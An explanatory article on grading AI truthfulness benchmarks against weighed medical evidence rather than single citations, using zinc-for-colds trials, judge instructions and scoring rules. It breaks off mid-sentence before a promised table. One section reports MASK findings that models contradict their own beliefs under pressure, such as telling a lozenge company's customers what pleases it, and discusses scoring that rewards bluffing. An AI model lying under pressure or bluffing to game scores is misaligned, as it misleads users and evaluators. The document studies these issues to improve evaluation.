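# Grading AI answers against weighed evidence instead of a single citation

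## How truthfulness tests mark answers, and how medicine weighs evidence

A truthfulness test asks questions of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and marks the replies against an answer key. Each answer in the key usually rests on a single research paper, web page or expert's note. Relying on single references has long been a problem in medicine, because studies of the same treatment often disagree. Medical researchers therefore developed methods for collecting all the studies on a question, combining them, and stating how much to trust the result. Some AI researchers now want model tests to use those methods.

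A model asked "Do zinc lozenges shorten colds?" might reply, "They may shorten a cold by about two days, but the evidence is weak." How that reply is marked depends on the evidence behind the test's answer key. If the test builder relied on *Effect of treatment with zinc gluconate or zinc acetate* (2000), which found little use for zinc against colds, the stored answer would be "no" and the reply would probably be marked wrong. If the builder picked a more favorable trial, the stored answer would be "yes", and the reply would pass or fail depending on how the marking instructions treat the word "may". The builder could also base the answer on all the trials together. *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold*, a 2024 review from Cochrane, an international organization that summarizes medical research, concluded that zinc may shorten a cold by about two days and rated the evidence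 for this as low in certainty. The reply matches the review on both points, so by that standard it is about as good as a short answer can be.

### The parts of a factuality test

A factuality test has a question, an answer key, a judge and a score. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, is a simple example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. Human annotators wrote each question to have one indisputable answer and attached a web page supporting that answer. A second annotator answered independently, and the team dropped the question if the two disagreed. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty. Some of the faults arose because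 reputable websites contradict each other, for instance on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

The judge compares the reply with the key. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive. Counting the words that the reply and the key share is cheap, but it fails on synonyms and abbreviations, as Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, note in presenting their suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Many tests now use a model judge: a second language model that receives the question, the key's answer, the reply and a page of marking instructions. SimpleQA's judge has three grades:

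- Correct: the reply fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge (wording that lowers the strength of a claim, such as "may" or "probably").
- Not attempted: the reply neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. That is reassuring for names and dates, but it is weak evidence about how a judge would handle hedges such as "may". Warner and colleagues see both a benefit and a problem in some recent judge models' ability to correct a poor reference answer, since the mark then no longer depends on the reference answer alone.

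Scoring a model by its percentage of correct answers rewards guessing, because a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. SimpleQA therefore takes the harmonic mean of the percentage correct among all questions and the percentage correct among attempted questions. Wei and colleagues concede that this still favors guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −*p* for a wrong answer. A model then gains on average from answering only if its probability of being right is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 1 and 90% when *p* is 9.

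*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets *p* at 1 for a test of 6,000 questions. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus 36%, but Claude scored higher because GPT-5 guessed wrongly much more often. So the scoring rule can change which model looks best. But none of these formulas has a term for a reply that expresses the right amount of doubt about an unsettled question.

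### Where the key comes from

Most answer keys for general-knowledge tests come from web pages or reference works. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions whose answers its makers confirmed in Wikipedia. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write questions from authoritative academic and industry publications.

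Medical tests draw on a wider range of material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) describe older datasets built on the abstracts of individual research articles. They also describe datasets taken from licensing exams, where examiners judge which answer is correct. For their own test, they used existing reviews and clinical guidelines. They collected 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews and had a language model turn each one into a question, with a verdict of "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence" and a separate label for the quality of the evidence. They checked 100 of these items by hand and found that 86% were fully consistent with the abstract.

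In a single-source answer key, each verdict rests on one paper, page or expert note. In a weighed key, each verdict rests on all the relevant studies and carries a certainty level. A key is weighed even if the builder copies each verdict and its certainty level from a single good review, because the reviewers had already gathered the studies.

The two kinds of key also need to handle conflicting sources differently. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the original SimpleQA, partly by looking for questions on which sources disagree. They corrected some, and removed 145 of the 1,218 questions then remaining because they were ambiguous or their sources did not agree closely enough. This makes sense for birthdays and distances, where a conflict usually means someone made a mistake. In medicine, the same rule would remove the question about zinc, and probably a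 good share of what patients ask.

### Factual answers and honest answers

A factuality evaluation checks whether an answer is true, while an honesty evaluation checks whether the model believes it. *Truthful AI* (2021) uses this distinction, defining an honest system as one that makes only statements it believes and a truthful system as one that makes only, or almost only, true statements. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the terms similarly and adds that even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest.

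Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so a test needs a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's consistent answer to neutral questions as its belief, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the model did better on factual questions than every other Claude model except Mythos 5, but had a lower honesty rate on MASK than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview.

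In the zinc case, a model might say that lozenges do nothing when asked neutrally, but tell customers that they may help when a lozenge company deploys it. The statement to customers passes a factuality test because it agrees with the Cochrane review, but it fails an honesty test because it contradicts the model's neutral answer. A better answer key can improve only the factuality test, since zinc trials can't show whether the model believed what it said.

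### How medicine weighs a body of evidence

The term "evidence-based medicine" dates from the early 1990s, when Gordon Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada argued that doctors should rely less on habit and authority and more on reading research critically. The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane had complained in the 1970s that his profession had no organized summary of its own trials, and an organization named after him began work in 1993. In 2000 an international group started developing GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) because medical bodies were rating evidence on many incompatible scales. GRADE is now the most widely used system of its kind.

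The basic tool is the systematic review, a study that uses a stated method to find, appraise and combine all eligible studies on a question. For zinc, the Cochrane reviewers searched six databases and two registers of clinical trials. They accepted only randomized trials in which chance decided who got zinc and who got a placebo. They excluded trials of products that mixed zinc with other vitamins, minerals or herbs. They then checked the remaining 34 trials, which had 8,526 participants, for flaws that could bias the results.

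Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Cochrane pooled eight trials of zinc as a treatment for the common cold, with 972 people, and found that it shortened colds by an average of 2.37 days. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from 0.53 to 4.21 days. The trials' results differed far more than chance would explain.

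People disagree about how to pool trials. Hemilä and Chalker (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Cochrane review on zinc for the common cold (2024)*, object that this calculation mixed lozenges with zinc given through the nose, and they consider the evidence for well-made lozenges to be strong. *Zinc Supplementation Reduces Common Cold Duration among Healthy Adults* pooled six trials of lozenges alone and found colds 2.25 days shorter, but still rated the certainty as low. Based on that review and the Cochrane review, "may shorten a cold by about two days" seems a fair verdict for lozenges too, though it is contested. A meta-analysis can also leave the direction of an effect uncertain. The older *A meta-analysis of zinc salts lozenges and the common cold* also combined six trials, and its confidence interval included both a large benefit and some harm.

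An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs, with reviews of randomized trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. The American Heart Association's version, as Wang and Chen summarize it, has three main levels: A for multiple randomized trials or meta-analyses, B for evidence such as a single randomized trial or non-randomized studies, and C for expert opinion or limited data. Such a ranking is quick to apply, but design is only part of what makes evidence trustworthy. All 34 zinc trials were randomized, yet Cochrane had mostly low or very low confidence in their results. Some trial reports didn't clearly describe how people were assigned to groups, and the way zinc was given varied widely between trials.

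Certainty of evidence is the broader idea. It means how confident one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate, or on the stated side of a threshold (that zinc shortens colds at all, say). The rating applies to a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one question and one outcome. GRADE has four levels, which raters assign by a set procedure:

- High: the true effect almost certainly lies close to the estimate.
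- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.
- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate.

Each outcome gets its own certainty rating, so one review can contain several. In the zinc review, treatment "probably" increases minor side effects (moderate certainty) and "may" shorten colds (low), while its effect on overall symptom severity is "uncertain" (very low). The reviewers chose these words to match the ratings, so dropping the "may" changes the finding.

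### Two things a hedge can mean

When a Cochrane reviewer writes that zinc "may" shorten colds, the hedge reflects the state of the research. When someone says "I think it was KVOS-TV, but I'm not sure", the fact is settled and the hedge reflects a gap in that person's knowledge. Looking up the answer would resolve this second kind of uncertainty, and Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they have tools such as web search. But someone who has read all 34 zinc trials should still say "may", and can say it with complete confidence, because reading the trials doesn't make their evidence stronger. A single sentence can express both kinds of uncertainty, as in "I believe the trials are weak, but I haven't checked."

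Marking instructions for short factual questions treat uncertainty as a sign that the speaker doesn't know the answer. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) gives the same grade to refusals, to "I don't know" and to replies "too vague to make a factual claim". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has its judge ignore any "linguistic cues" in a reply. That is reasonable when the correct answer is a name or a date, but the correct answer about zinc includes a hedge, and a judge that ignores it cannot tell "may shorten colds" from "shortens colds".

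A related term, "calibrated", also has two uses. In the usual one, a speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 75% of the answers they give with 75% confidence are correct. Checking this takes many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that the models consistently overstated it.

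In the other use, wording is calibrated if it matches the strength of the evidence. An examiner can assess this in a single sentence if the answer key records how strong the evidence is. For example, "Zinc lozenges shorten colds by two days" over-claims because it is firmer than the trials allow, while "There is no evidence that zinc does anything for a cold" under-claims. A model could be very well calibrated in the usual sense, with percentages that match its record on dates and names, and still leave out every "may" when it reports medical research.

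One reliable web page is enough to confirm the name of a television station, and a systematic review would be excessive. For a question about zinc, relying on a single paper can make the answer key misleading. But weighing the evidence takes far more work, and experts may still dispute the verdict. Should truthfulness tests adopt medicine's methods for weighing evidence, and if so, for which questions?

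## What goes wrong when one source is the answer key

Relying on a single source can make an answer key wrong or incomplete. The source may leave out a true claim, or other studies may contradict it. Later research may overturn it, or the journal may retract it. The test builder may have picked it for its firm result when the research as a whole is unsettled. Builders can also make mistakes when turning a source into a stored answer. Better marking instructions fix only some of these problems.

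### True claims that the source leaves out

Reference answers are often only a few words long, while chatbots tend to write paragraphs. One dataset has "Melbourne" as the answer to which city the River Yarra flows through. A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. A model judge marked this as a hallucination, the field's term for made-up content, apparently because the reference doesn't mention Victoria. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures how common the problem is.

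Tests often treat two separate criteria as one. Let *a* be an answer, *R* a reference, and each *c* an individual claim in the answer.

- Reference faithfulness: the judge flags *a* if *R* fails to support any claim *c* in it (in symbols, *R* ⊭ *c*).
- Factual correctness: the judge flags *a* if *R* contradicts any claim *c* in it (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*), or if any *c* is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

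Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". Both criteria accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon". Both also reject "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false and isn't in the reference. They disagree only when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, as in the Melbourne reply.

To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues had each of three small open models answer the same 300 questions from three widely used datasets, which gave 900 answers. One dataset contains trivia, another has questions that require combining several facts, and the third plays on common misconceptions. A human annotator labeled every answer for factual correctness and looked things up when the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271. Their Cohen's kappa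 was 0.81, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

Seven model judges then labeled the same answers. Their first instructions defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support. The second set distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims that contradicted it. The table gives the results for the 300 answers written by the model Llama-3-8B. A false positive is an answer that the judge flagged and the human accepted, and a miss is one that the human flagged and the judge accepted.

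| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness instructions | Kappa, correctness instructions | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
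| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

Under the first instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged about two thirds of the answers that the human had accepted. It did even worse on answers from another model, Mistral-7B, wrongly flagging 144 of them, with a kappa of 0.021, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed little with the new instructions, because most had already matched the human's under the stricter wording. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differ. Both were leading models when the study ran, so a builder can't assume that a strong judge will infer the intended criterion. The weakest judge, Llama-3-8B, got worse with the new instructions. It stopped flagging good answers but let through many more bad ones.

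The second set of instructions was also longer and more structured than the first, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a structured version of each criterion and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers four times. The faithfulness versions scored 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (structured), and the correctness versions scored 0.714 (short) and 0.739 (structured). So the improvement came from the change of criterion, and adding structure to the faithfulness instructions lowered the score.

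The researchers also tested whether the additions caused these false positives. They had a model cut the 140 answers that both humans had accepted down to the core answer, without rewording. After people checked the cuts, 138 pairs remained, and the average length had fallen from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness instructions, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went the other way. Additions therefore account for more than half of these false positives, but not all.

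These are strong results for short factual questions in English. They are a weaker guide to medicine, because medical answers are longer and none of the three datasets specializes in the subject. Even with the better instructions, the three best judges' grades differed from the human's on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of the longest complete ones. One person also did much of the human labeling.

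Long answers raise the same problem when the reference is a whole document. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests methods for training models to make fewer false statements, and counts a claim as factual only if the matching Wikipedia page supports it. By that measure, 29.6% of the claims in one untrained model's biographies were factual. According to the paper's limitations section, some of the other claims are correct but missing from the page, so the result doesn't show how many were false. The measure can still help to compare training methods if they all produce correct but unlisted claims at a similar rate.

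Reference faithfulness is the right criterion for tasks such as summarizing a supplied document, but it is a mistake to use it to measure whether a model's claims are true.

### Sources that other studies contradict

Conflicting studies are a harder case than a missing detail, which is at least compatible with the reference. For example, two respectable studies of zinc lozenges give opposite answers. Mossad, Macknin and colleagues (1996) reported a large benefit in *Zinc Gluconate Lozenges for Treating the Common Cold*, but Hemilä, Haukka and colleagues (2020) found none in *Zinc acetate lozenges for the treatment of the common cold*. Both trials were randomized and double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the staff treating them knew who had received zinc.

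| | Mossad and colleagues | Hemilä and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 99 employees of a US clinic | 87 working adults in Finland |
| Zinc per lozenge | 13.3 mg, as zinc gluconate | 13 mg, as zinc acetate |
| Schedule | Every two hours while awake, until symptoms ended | Six a day, for at most five days |
| Result | Median cold of 4.4 days with zinc and 7.6 with placebo (P < 0.001) | Recovery rate with zinc 0.68 times that with placebo (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.08) |
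| Likely stored answer | "Yes, by about three days" | "No" |

A ratio below 1 means that people taking zinc recovered more slowly, but the Finnish trial's interval includes 1, so the trial shows no clear difference between zinc and placebo. The two groups recovered at similar rates during the five days of treatment, but the zinc group recovered more slowly in the two days afterwards.

A model that tells users lozenges shorten colds by three days would pass if the answer key came from the American trial and fail if it came from the Finnish one, even though both keys report their sources accurately. A benchmark with many such questions would partly measure whether a model's answers happen to match the papers the builder chose.

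The obvious differences between the two trials don't settle which is better. People in the American trial took about six lozenges a day, so the daily amount of zinc was almost the same in both. The type of zinc and the length of treatment did differ, and either might matter. The lozenges in the American trial came from the Quigley Corporation, a detail that appears in the full paper but not in the abstract, where a hurried builder would look. In the University of Helsinki's announcement, *zinc lozenges did not shorten duration colds*, Hemilä says that his trial neither confirms that lozenges are useful nor refutes the earlier positive studies. Storing "no" in the answer key because of this trial therefore overstates his conclusion. He suggests that future trials use more zinc, slower-dissolving lozenges and longer treatment.

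Other trials disagree just as much. The table *Effect of Zinc Lozenges on Common Cold Episodes of Natural Origin* lists trials in which colds averaged 4.0 days with zinc and 7.1 with placebo, others in which they lasted about as long in both groups, and one in which they lasted longer with zinc (12.1 days against 7.7). Even a single paper can support two different answer keys, depending on which of its results the builder had in mind. *Effect of treatment with zinc gluconate or zinc acetate* reports two trials. Among 273 volunteers whom the researchers had infected with a cold virus, zinc gluconate cut the median illness from 3.5 days to 2.5. Among 281 people with natural colds, neither type of zinc had any effect.

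The trials still disagree when pooled, but the pooled analysis reports the disagreement. *Zinc Supplementation Reduces Common Cold Duration among Healthy Adults* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.12 to 3.39 days for the benefit of lozenges across its six trials. It also reports an *I*² of 83%, meaning that about five sixths of the variation between the trials' results is more than chance would explain. The review's low certainty rating reflects this inconsistency and flaws in the trials' design. Mossad and colleagues mention that three of seven earlier trials had found a benefit, but a stored answer of "yes, by about three days" leaves that out.

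### Findings that later research overturns

Zinc might be an unusually messy topic, so it helps to know how often a prominent finding fails to hold up. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis looked at 49 clinical studies that other papers had each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 had reported that a treatment worked. He compared them with later studies that were larger or better designed:

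- The later research contradicted 7 of the 45 (16%).
- It found a weaker effect than the original in another 7 (16%).
- It agreed with 20 (44%).
- For the remaining 11 (24%), nobody had carried out a comparable test.

Of the 34 findings that faced a real test, 14 (41%) were wrong or exaggerated. This happened to 5 of the 6 non-randomized studies but only 9 of the 39 randomized trials. A builder who must rely on one paper should therefore prefer a randomized trial, but the risk is still considerable. The sample consists of famous papers, which may attract more replication attempts than ordinary ones and may have reported unusually striking effects, so it is a poor basis for estimating the error rate of a typical answer key. It does show that fame and publication in a good journal give little assurance that a finding is right.

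Trials can also overturn established medical practices. Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) searched more than 3,000 randomized trials in three leading medical journals and found 396 "medical reversals", in which a trial showed that an established practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative. This 13% rate can't be applied to medical practice as a whole, because many of the trials tested new treatments and researchers may be more likely to test a practice they already doubt. But for each of the 396 practices, a textbook or guideline written before the trial could supply a confidently worded but false answer key.

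*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) includes 395 of this catalogue's reversals in a collection of medical claims, as examples in which the strength of the evidence doesn't match the truth of the claim. It marks them as false, but nearly all as having had strong support before their reversal. An automatic rule assigned those grades, so a careful GRADE assessment might not have rated the old evidence as high. Some of the practices may have rested on little more than habit. Still, the reversals are a reminder that a weighed key can also go out of date. Its advantage is that users can judge how likely that is from the stated level of certainty.

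Retraction can cause the same problem more abruptly. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among COVID-19 patients. The journal retracted it about two weeks later, after the company that had supplied the data refused to let independent reviewers examine them. A test built between those dates could have cited a leading journal for an answer that lost its support when the study was retracted. The stored answer would look the same afterward, so the builder might not notice without checking the source again.

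### Sources picked because they are firm

Test makers want questions with definite answers, so in practice they tend to choose papers with definite findings, rather than choosing more or less at random as we have assumed so far. It is easy to turn "zinc shortened colds by three days" into a question and an answer, but hard to do the same with "we found no clear difference and more research is needed".

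The same collection of medical claims shows how this can happen unintentionally. One of its sources is a dataset of findings from individual trials. If a trial found a statistically significant effect, Tayebi Arasteh's procedure stores the finding as true and its opposite as false. If the trial found no significant effect, the procedure marks the claim as uncertain. This dataset supplies 6,962 of the 7,188 claims that the collection labels true. The rule is reasonable for his purpose, which includes studying how models represent true and false statements written in the same style, but it would be a bad rule for a factuality test. Such a test would get one true claim and one false claim from the American zinc trial, and no verdict from the Finnish trial.

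Choosing only statistically significant results also exaggerates effects, even if every trial is honest and well run. Suppose that lozenges really shorten colds by one day, and that each trial's estimate has a standard error of one day. By the usual threshold, an estimate is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 days. About one trial in six would reach that by luck, and the average estimate among those would be about 2.5 days. An answer key built only from significant trials would therefore list, on average, two and a half times the true effect, and a model that gave the correct figure would appear wrong. This may partly explain why later studies so often found weaker effects than the famous papers Ioannidis examined.

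News coverage adds to the problem. In *Do zinc lozenges shorten common colds?*, the journalist Nathan Seppa counted five earlier studies that had found a benefit and five that had not. He then reported that a new trial of 48 people, in which zinc nearly halved the length of colds, had shifted the evidence in its favor. The paper with the two larger trials, including the one that found no effect on natural colds, came out later that year. A builder who relied on Seppa's article before then would have had a clear, recent source that mentioned the contrary studies, and would probably still have stored "yes".

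### Mistakes in the key itself

Audits suggest that builders often copy the source incorrectly, which is a separate problem from those above. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks for fact-checking models. Each item has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

Each item took about four minutes to read, which was too long to read them all, so they used models to find the suspicious ones. Four models judged each statement. When at least one disagreed with the human label, three model judges assessed whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. That left 344 items for people to read. Of these, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of the whole set. In the other 68, the model was wrong. The true number of faults is probably higher,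 because nobody reread the items on which all four models agreed with the label.

Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous items changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a small specialist model, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second and the leader stayed the same. So label errors of this size matter most when comparing models with similar scores, which is often what a benchmark's users care about.

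Two annotators working independently initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, which the procedure had picked for being hard. Some items were ambiguous because the document used vague language or gave incomplete information. In others, the verdict depended on background knowledge or on rounding, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3". The labels record only whether a document supports a statement, so even a perfectly corrected label would not show whether the document was right.

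*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, used an AI literature-search agent and human experts to compare the stored answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. It estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly conflict with about 29% of those answers. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The stored answer is oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically "noble".

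The way the makers collected questions probably contributed. They kept a question only if leading models failed to match its stored answer. That rule removes easy questions, but it also favors questions whose stored answer is wrong, because a model that answers correctly won't match it. Reviewers could have caught such cases, but the makers didn't require them to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

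The 29% figure should be treated with some caution, because a paper that conflicts with an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong, just as the Finnish trial doesn't prove that zinc is useless. The exam's makers ran their own expert review of a similar subset and put the figure at about 18%. They have since started a version that they revise as people report errors, and released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Even at 18%, a model that answered every question correctly would lose nearly a fifth of the marks in those subjects.

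### What better marking instructions can fix

New instructions largely fix the problem of true additions. They take almost no effort to add, and in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues they helped six of the seven judges on the answers shown above. But a judge that may no longer reject a claim just because the reference lacks it needs another way to determine whether the claim is true. The human annotators could search the web, while the judges had only the question, the reference, the answer and whatever they had learned in training. That is probably enough to check the capital of Victoria. It is less reliable for checking how often zinc causes nausea, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is marking.

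Better instructions can't fix an answer key that other studies contradict, because factual correctness is defined so that any claim the reference contradicts counts as an error, even if the claim is true. With the Finnish trial as the reference, a judge that followed the improved instructions perfectly would still reject "zinc lozenges shorten colds". The same problem arises with overturned findings, retracted papers and results picked for their firmness. In each case, the information needed to correct the grade is in documents the judge was not given.

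A builder could tell the judge to overrule the key whenever the key seems wrong. *Medmarks* reports that some recent judges already do this. This would keep some good answers from being marked wrong, and it might work well for a well-known retraction. But the verdict would then depend on the judge's memory of the research, which nobody has written down and which can change when the builder switches judges. If the judge can weigh the studies, it is better to have it do so once and record the result so that people can check it.

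Fixing copying errors requires someone to reread the source and compare it with the stored answer, but not necessarily new instructions or more studies. Seo and colleagues show that models can cut this rereading to about a fifth of the items.

To find out which fault dominates, a builder can sample the answers the judge rejected and check whether the reference contradicts them. If it usually doesn't, the marking instructions are the first thing to change. If it usually does, the next step is to reread the reference and then look for other studies.

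## How hedged answers come to be marked wrong

The answer "zinc lozenges may shorten a cold, but the evidence is weak" can lose marks for several reasons. The scoring formula may have no way to score a hedge, the benchmark's builder may have filled the answer key with papers that reach firm conclusions, or the hedged wording may sway the judge. Each problem needs its own fix, and fixing one can make another worse.

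### Right-or-wrong marking rewards a firm guess

When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, the average score for a guess equals its probability of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests may train models to bluff, much as school exams do with students. They imagine a Model A that signals its doubts correctly and never makes anything up. Model B, which is similar except that it always guesses when unsure, gets a higher score on these tests.

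Kalai and colleagues then looked at how ten popular benchmarks award marks, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use strict right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a model grade replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains made-up content. They conclude that extra tests for hallucination will do little good while the main tests reward guessing. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from the tests.

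Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the penalty is 3. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip.)

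Wei and colleagues had suggested this penalty for SimpleQA, and the new part is telling the model the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, raising the penalty shifts the advantage from models that guess to models that decline when unsure, so the ranking depends on a number the models weren't given. Some testers hide it on purpose. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and sets the penalty at 4, so that answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. It gives the products only the questions, to measure how readily they decline to answer in ordinary use.

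Suppose a model is asked whether zinc lozenges shorten colds, and there is a 60% chance that the stored answer is "yes" and a 40% chance that it is "no". The table shows the expected score for several replies.

| Reply | Right-or-wrong marking | Penalty of 3 (*t* = 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| "No" | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "They may, but the evidence is weak", which the judge files as not attempted | 0 | 0 |
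| The same reply, which the judge files as incorrect | 0 | −3 |

The penalty removes the reward for a firm guess. But the hedged reply can at best tie with "I don't know", although it is far more useful to someone with a cold. If the judge marks it incorrect, the penalty lowers its score from zero to the worst in the table. Adding a penalty without changing how the judge treats hedges could therefore make the test harsher on careful answers.

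How a hedged answer is graded depends on small details of the marking instructions. Under SimpleQA's rules, "may shorten a cold" is incorrect if the stored answer is "no", because a hedged contradiction is still marked as a contradiction. If the stored answer is "yes", one judge might accept the reply while another decides that it never commits to an answer. *Cortex* instructs judges to mark "incomplete" replies as incorrect and "too vague" replies as not attempted, and a judge could reasonably put "may" in either group. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports its share of not-attempted replies as the "hedging rate", which treats hedging and declining to answer as the same thing.

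Human raters also put replies in the wrong category. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models factual questions, some of which lacked a crucial detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The rubric had a separate category for replies that declined or only asked for more information, but the two human raters had marked many of these replies incorrect. An audit moved 247 of them to the right category. Both raters had broken the rule in the same way, so their 92.5% agreement on the answers both had scored did not reveal the problem.

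Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since a model can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. Their proposal is about whether to answer, and it works best for questions such as someone's birthday, where a model should give the date if it has it and otherwise answer "I don't know".

Models may also fail to follow a stated threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument published in *Nature*, includes a case study of four leading models. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% each would have scored better by never answering.

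Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found an even weaker response. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. So these models responded strongly to being offered the option to abstain, but hardly at all to the penalty for a mistake. Larger models may do better, as the *Nature* results suggest, but a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model is taking into account how likely it is to be right.

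### A slanted key rewards overconfidence

A test can avoid having to classify hedged answers as right or wrong by asking for a probability. The usual score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

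It is closely related to the threshold penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of that penalty, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and abstaining earns 0. Suppose a model has confidence *q* and answers at every threshold below *q*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong answer loses *q*²/2. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit the formula

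½ × [*y* − (*y* − *q*)²].

The squared term is the Brier score. A single threshold tests only whether the model's confidence is above one level, while the Brier score in effect tests every level at once. Neither can give a model knowledge it lacks, and both assume the answer key is correct.

This last assumption matters when the answer key is drawn mostly from papers that state firm conclusions. Suppose that 60 out of 100 similar claims, for example that some supplement helps with some ailment, are true, and the model cannot tell which. The honest probability to report for each claim is 0.6, but an overconfident model reports 0.9.

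First, imagine a key with no errors, so that 60 of the stored answers are "yes". Then imagine a builder who looks for one firm paper on each claim. The builder finds a positive one for all 60 true claims and also for 30 of the 40 false ones. Now 90 of the stored answers are "yes". The average Brier scores are:

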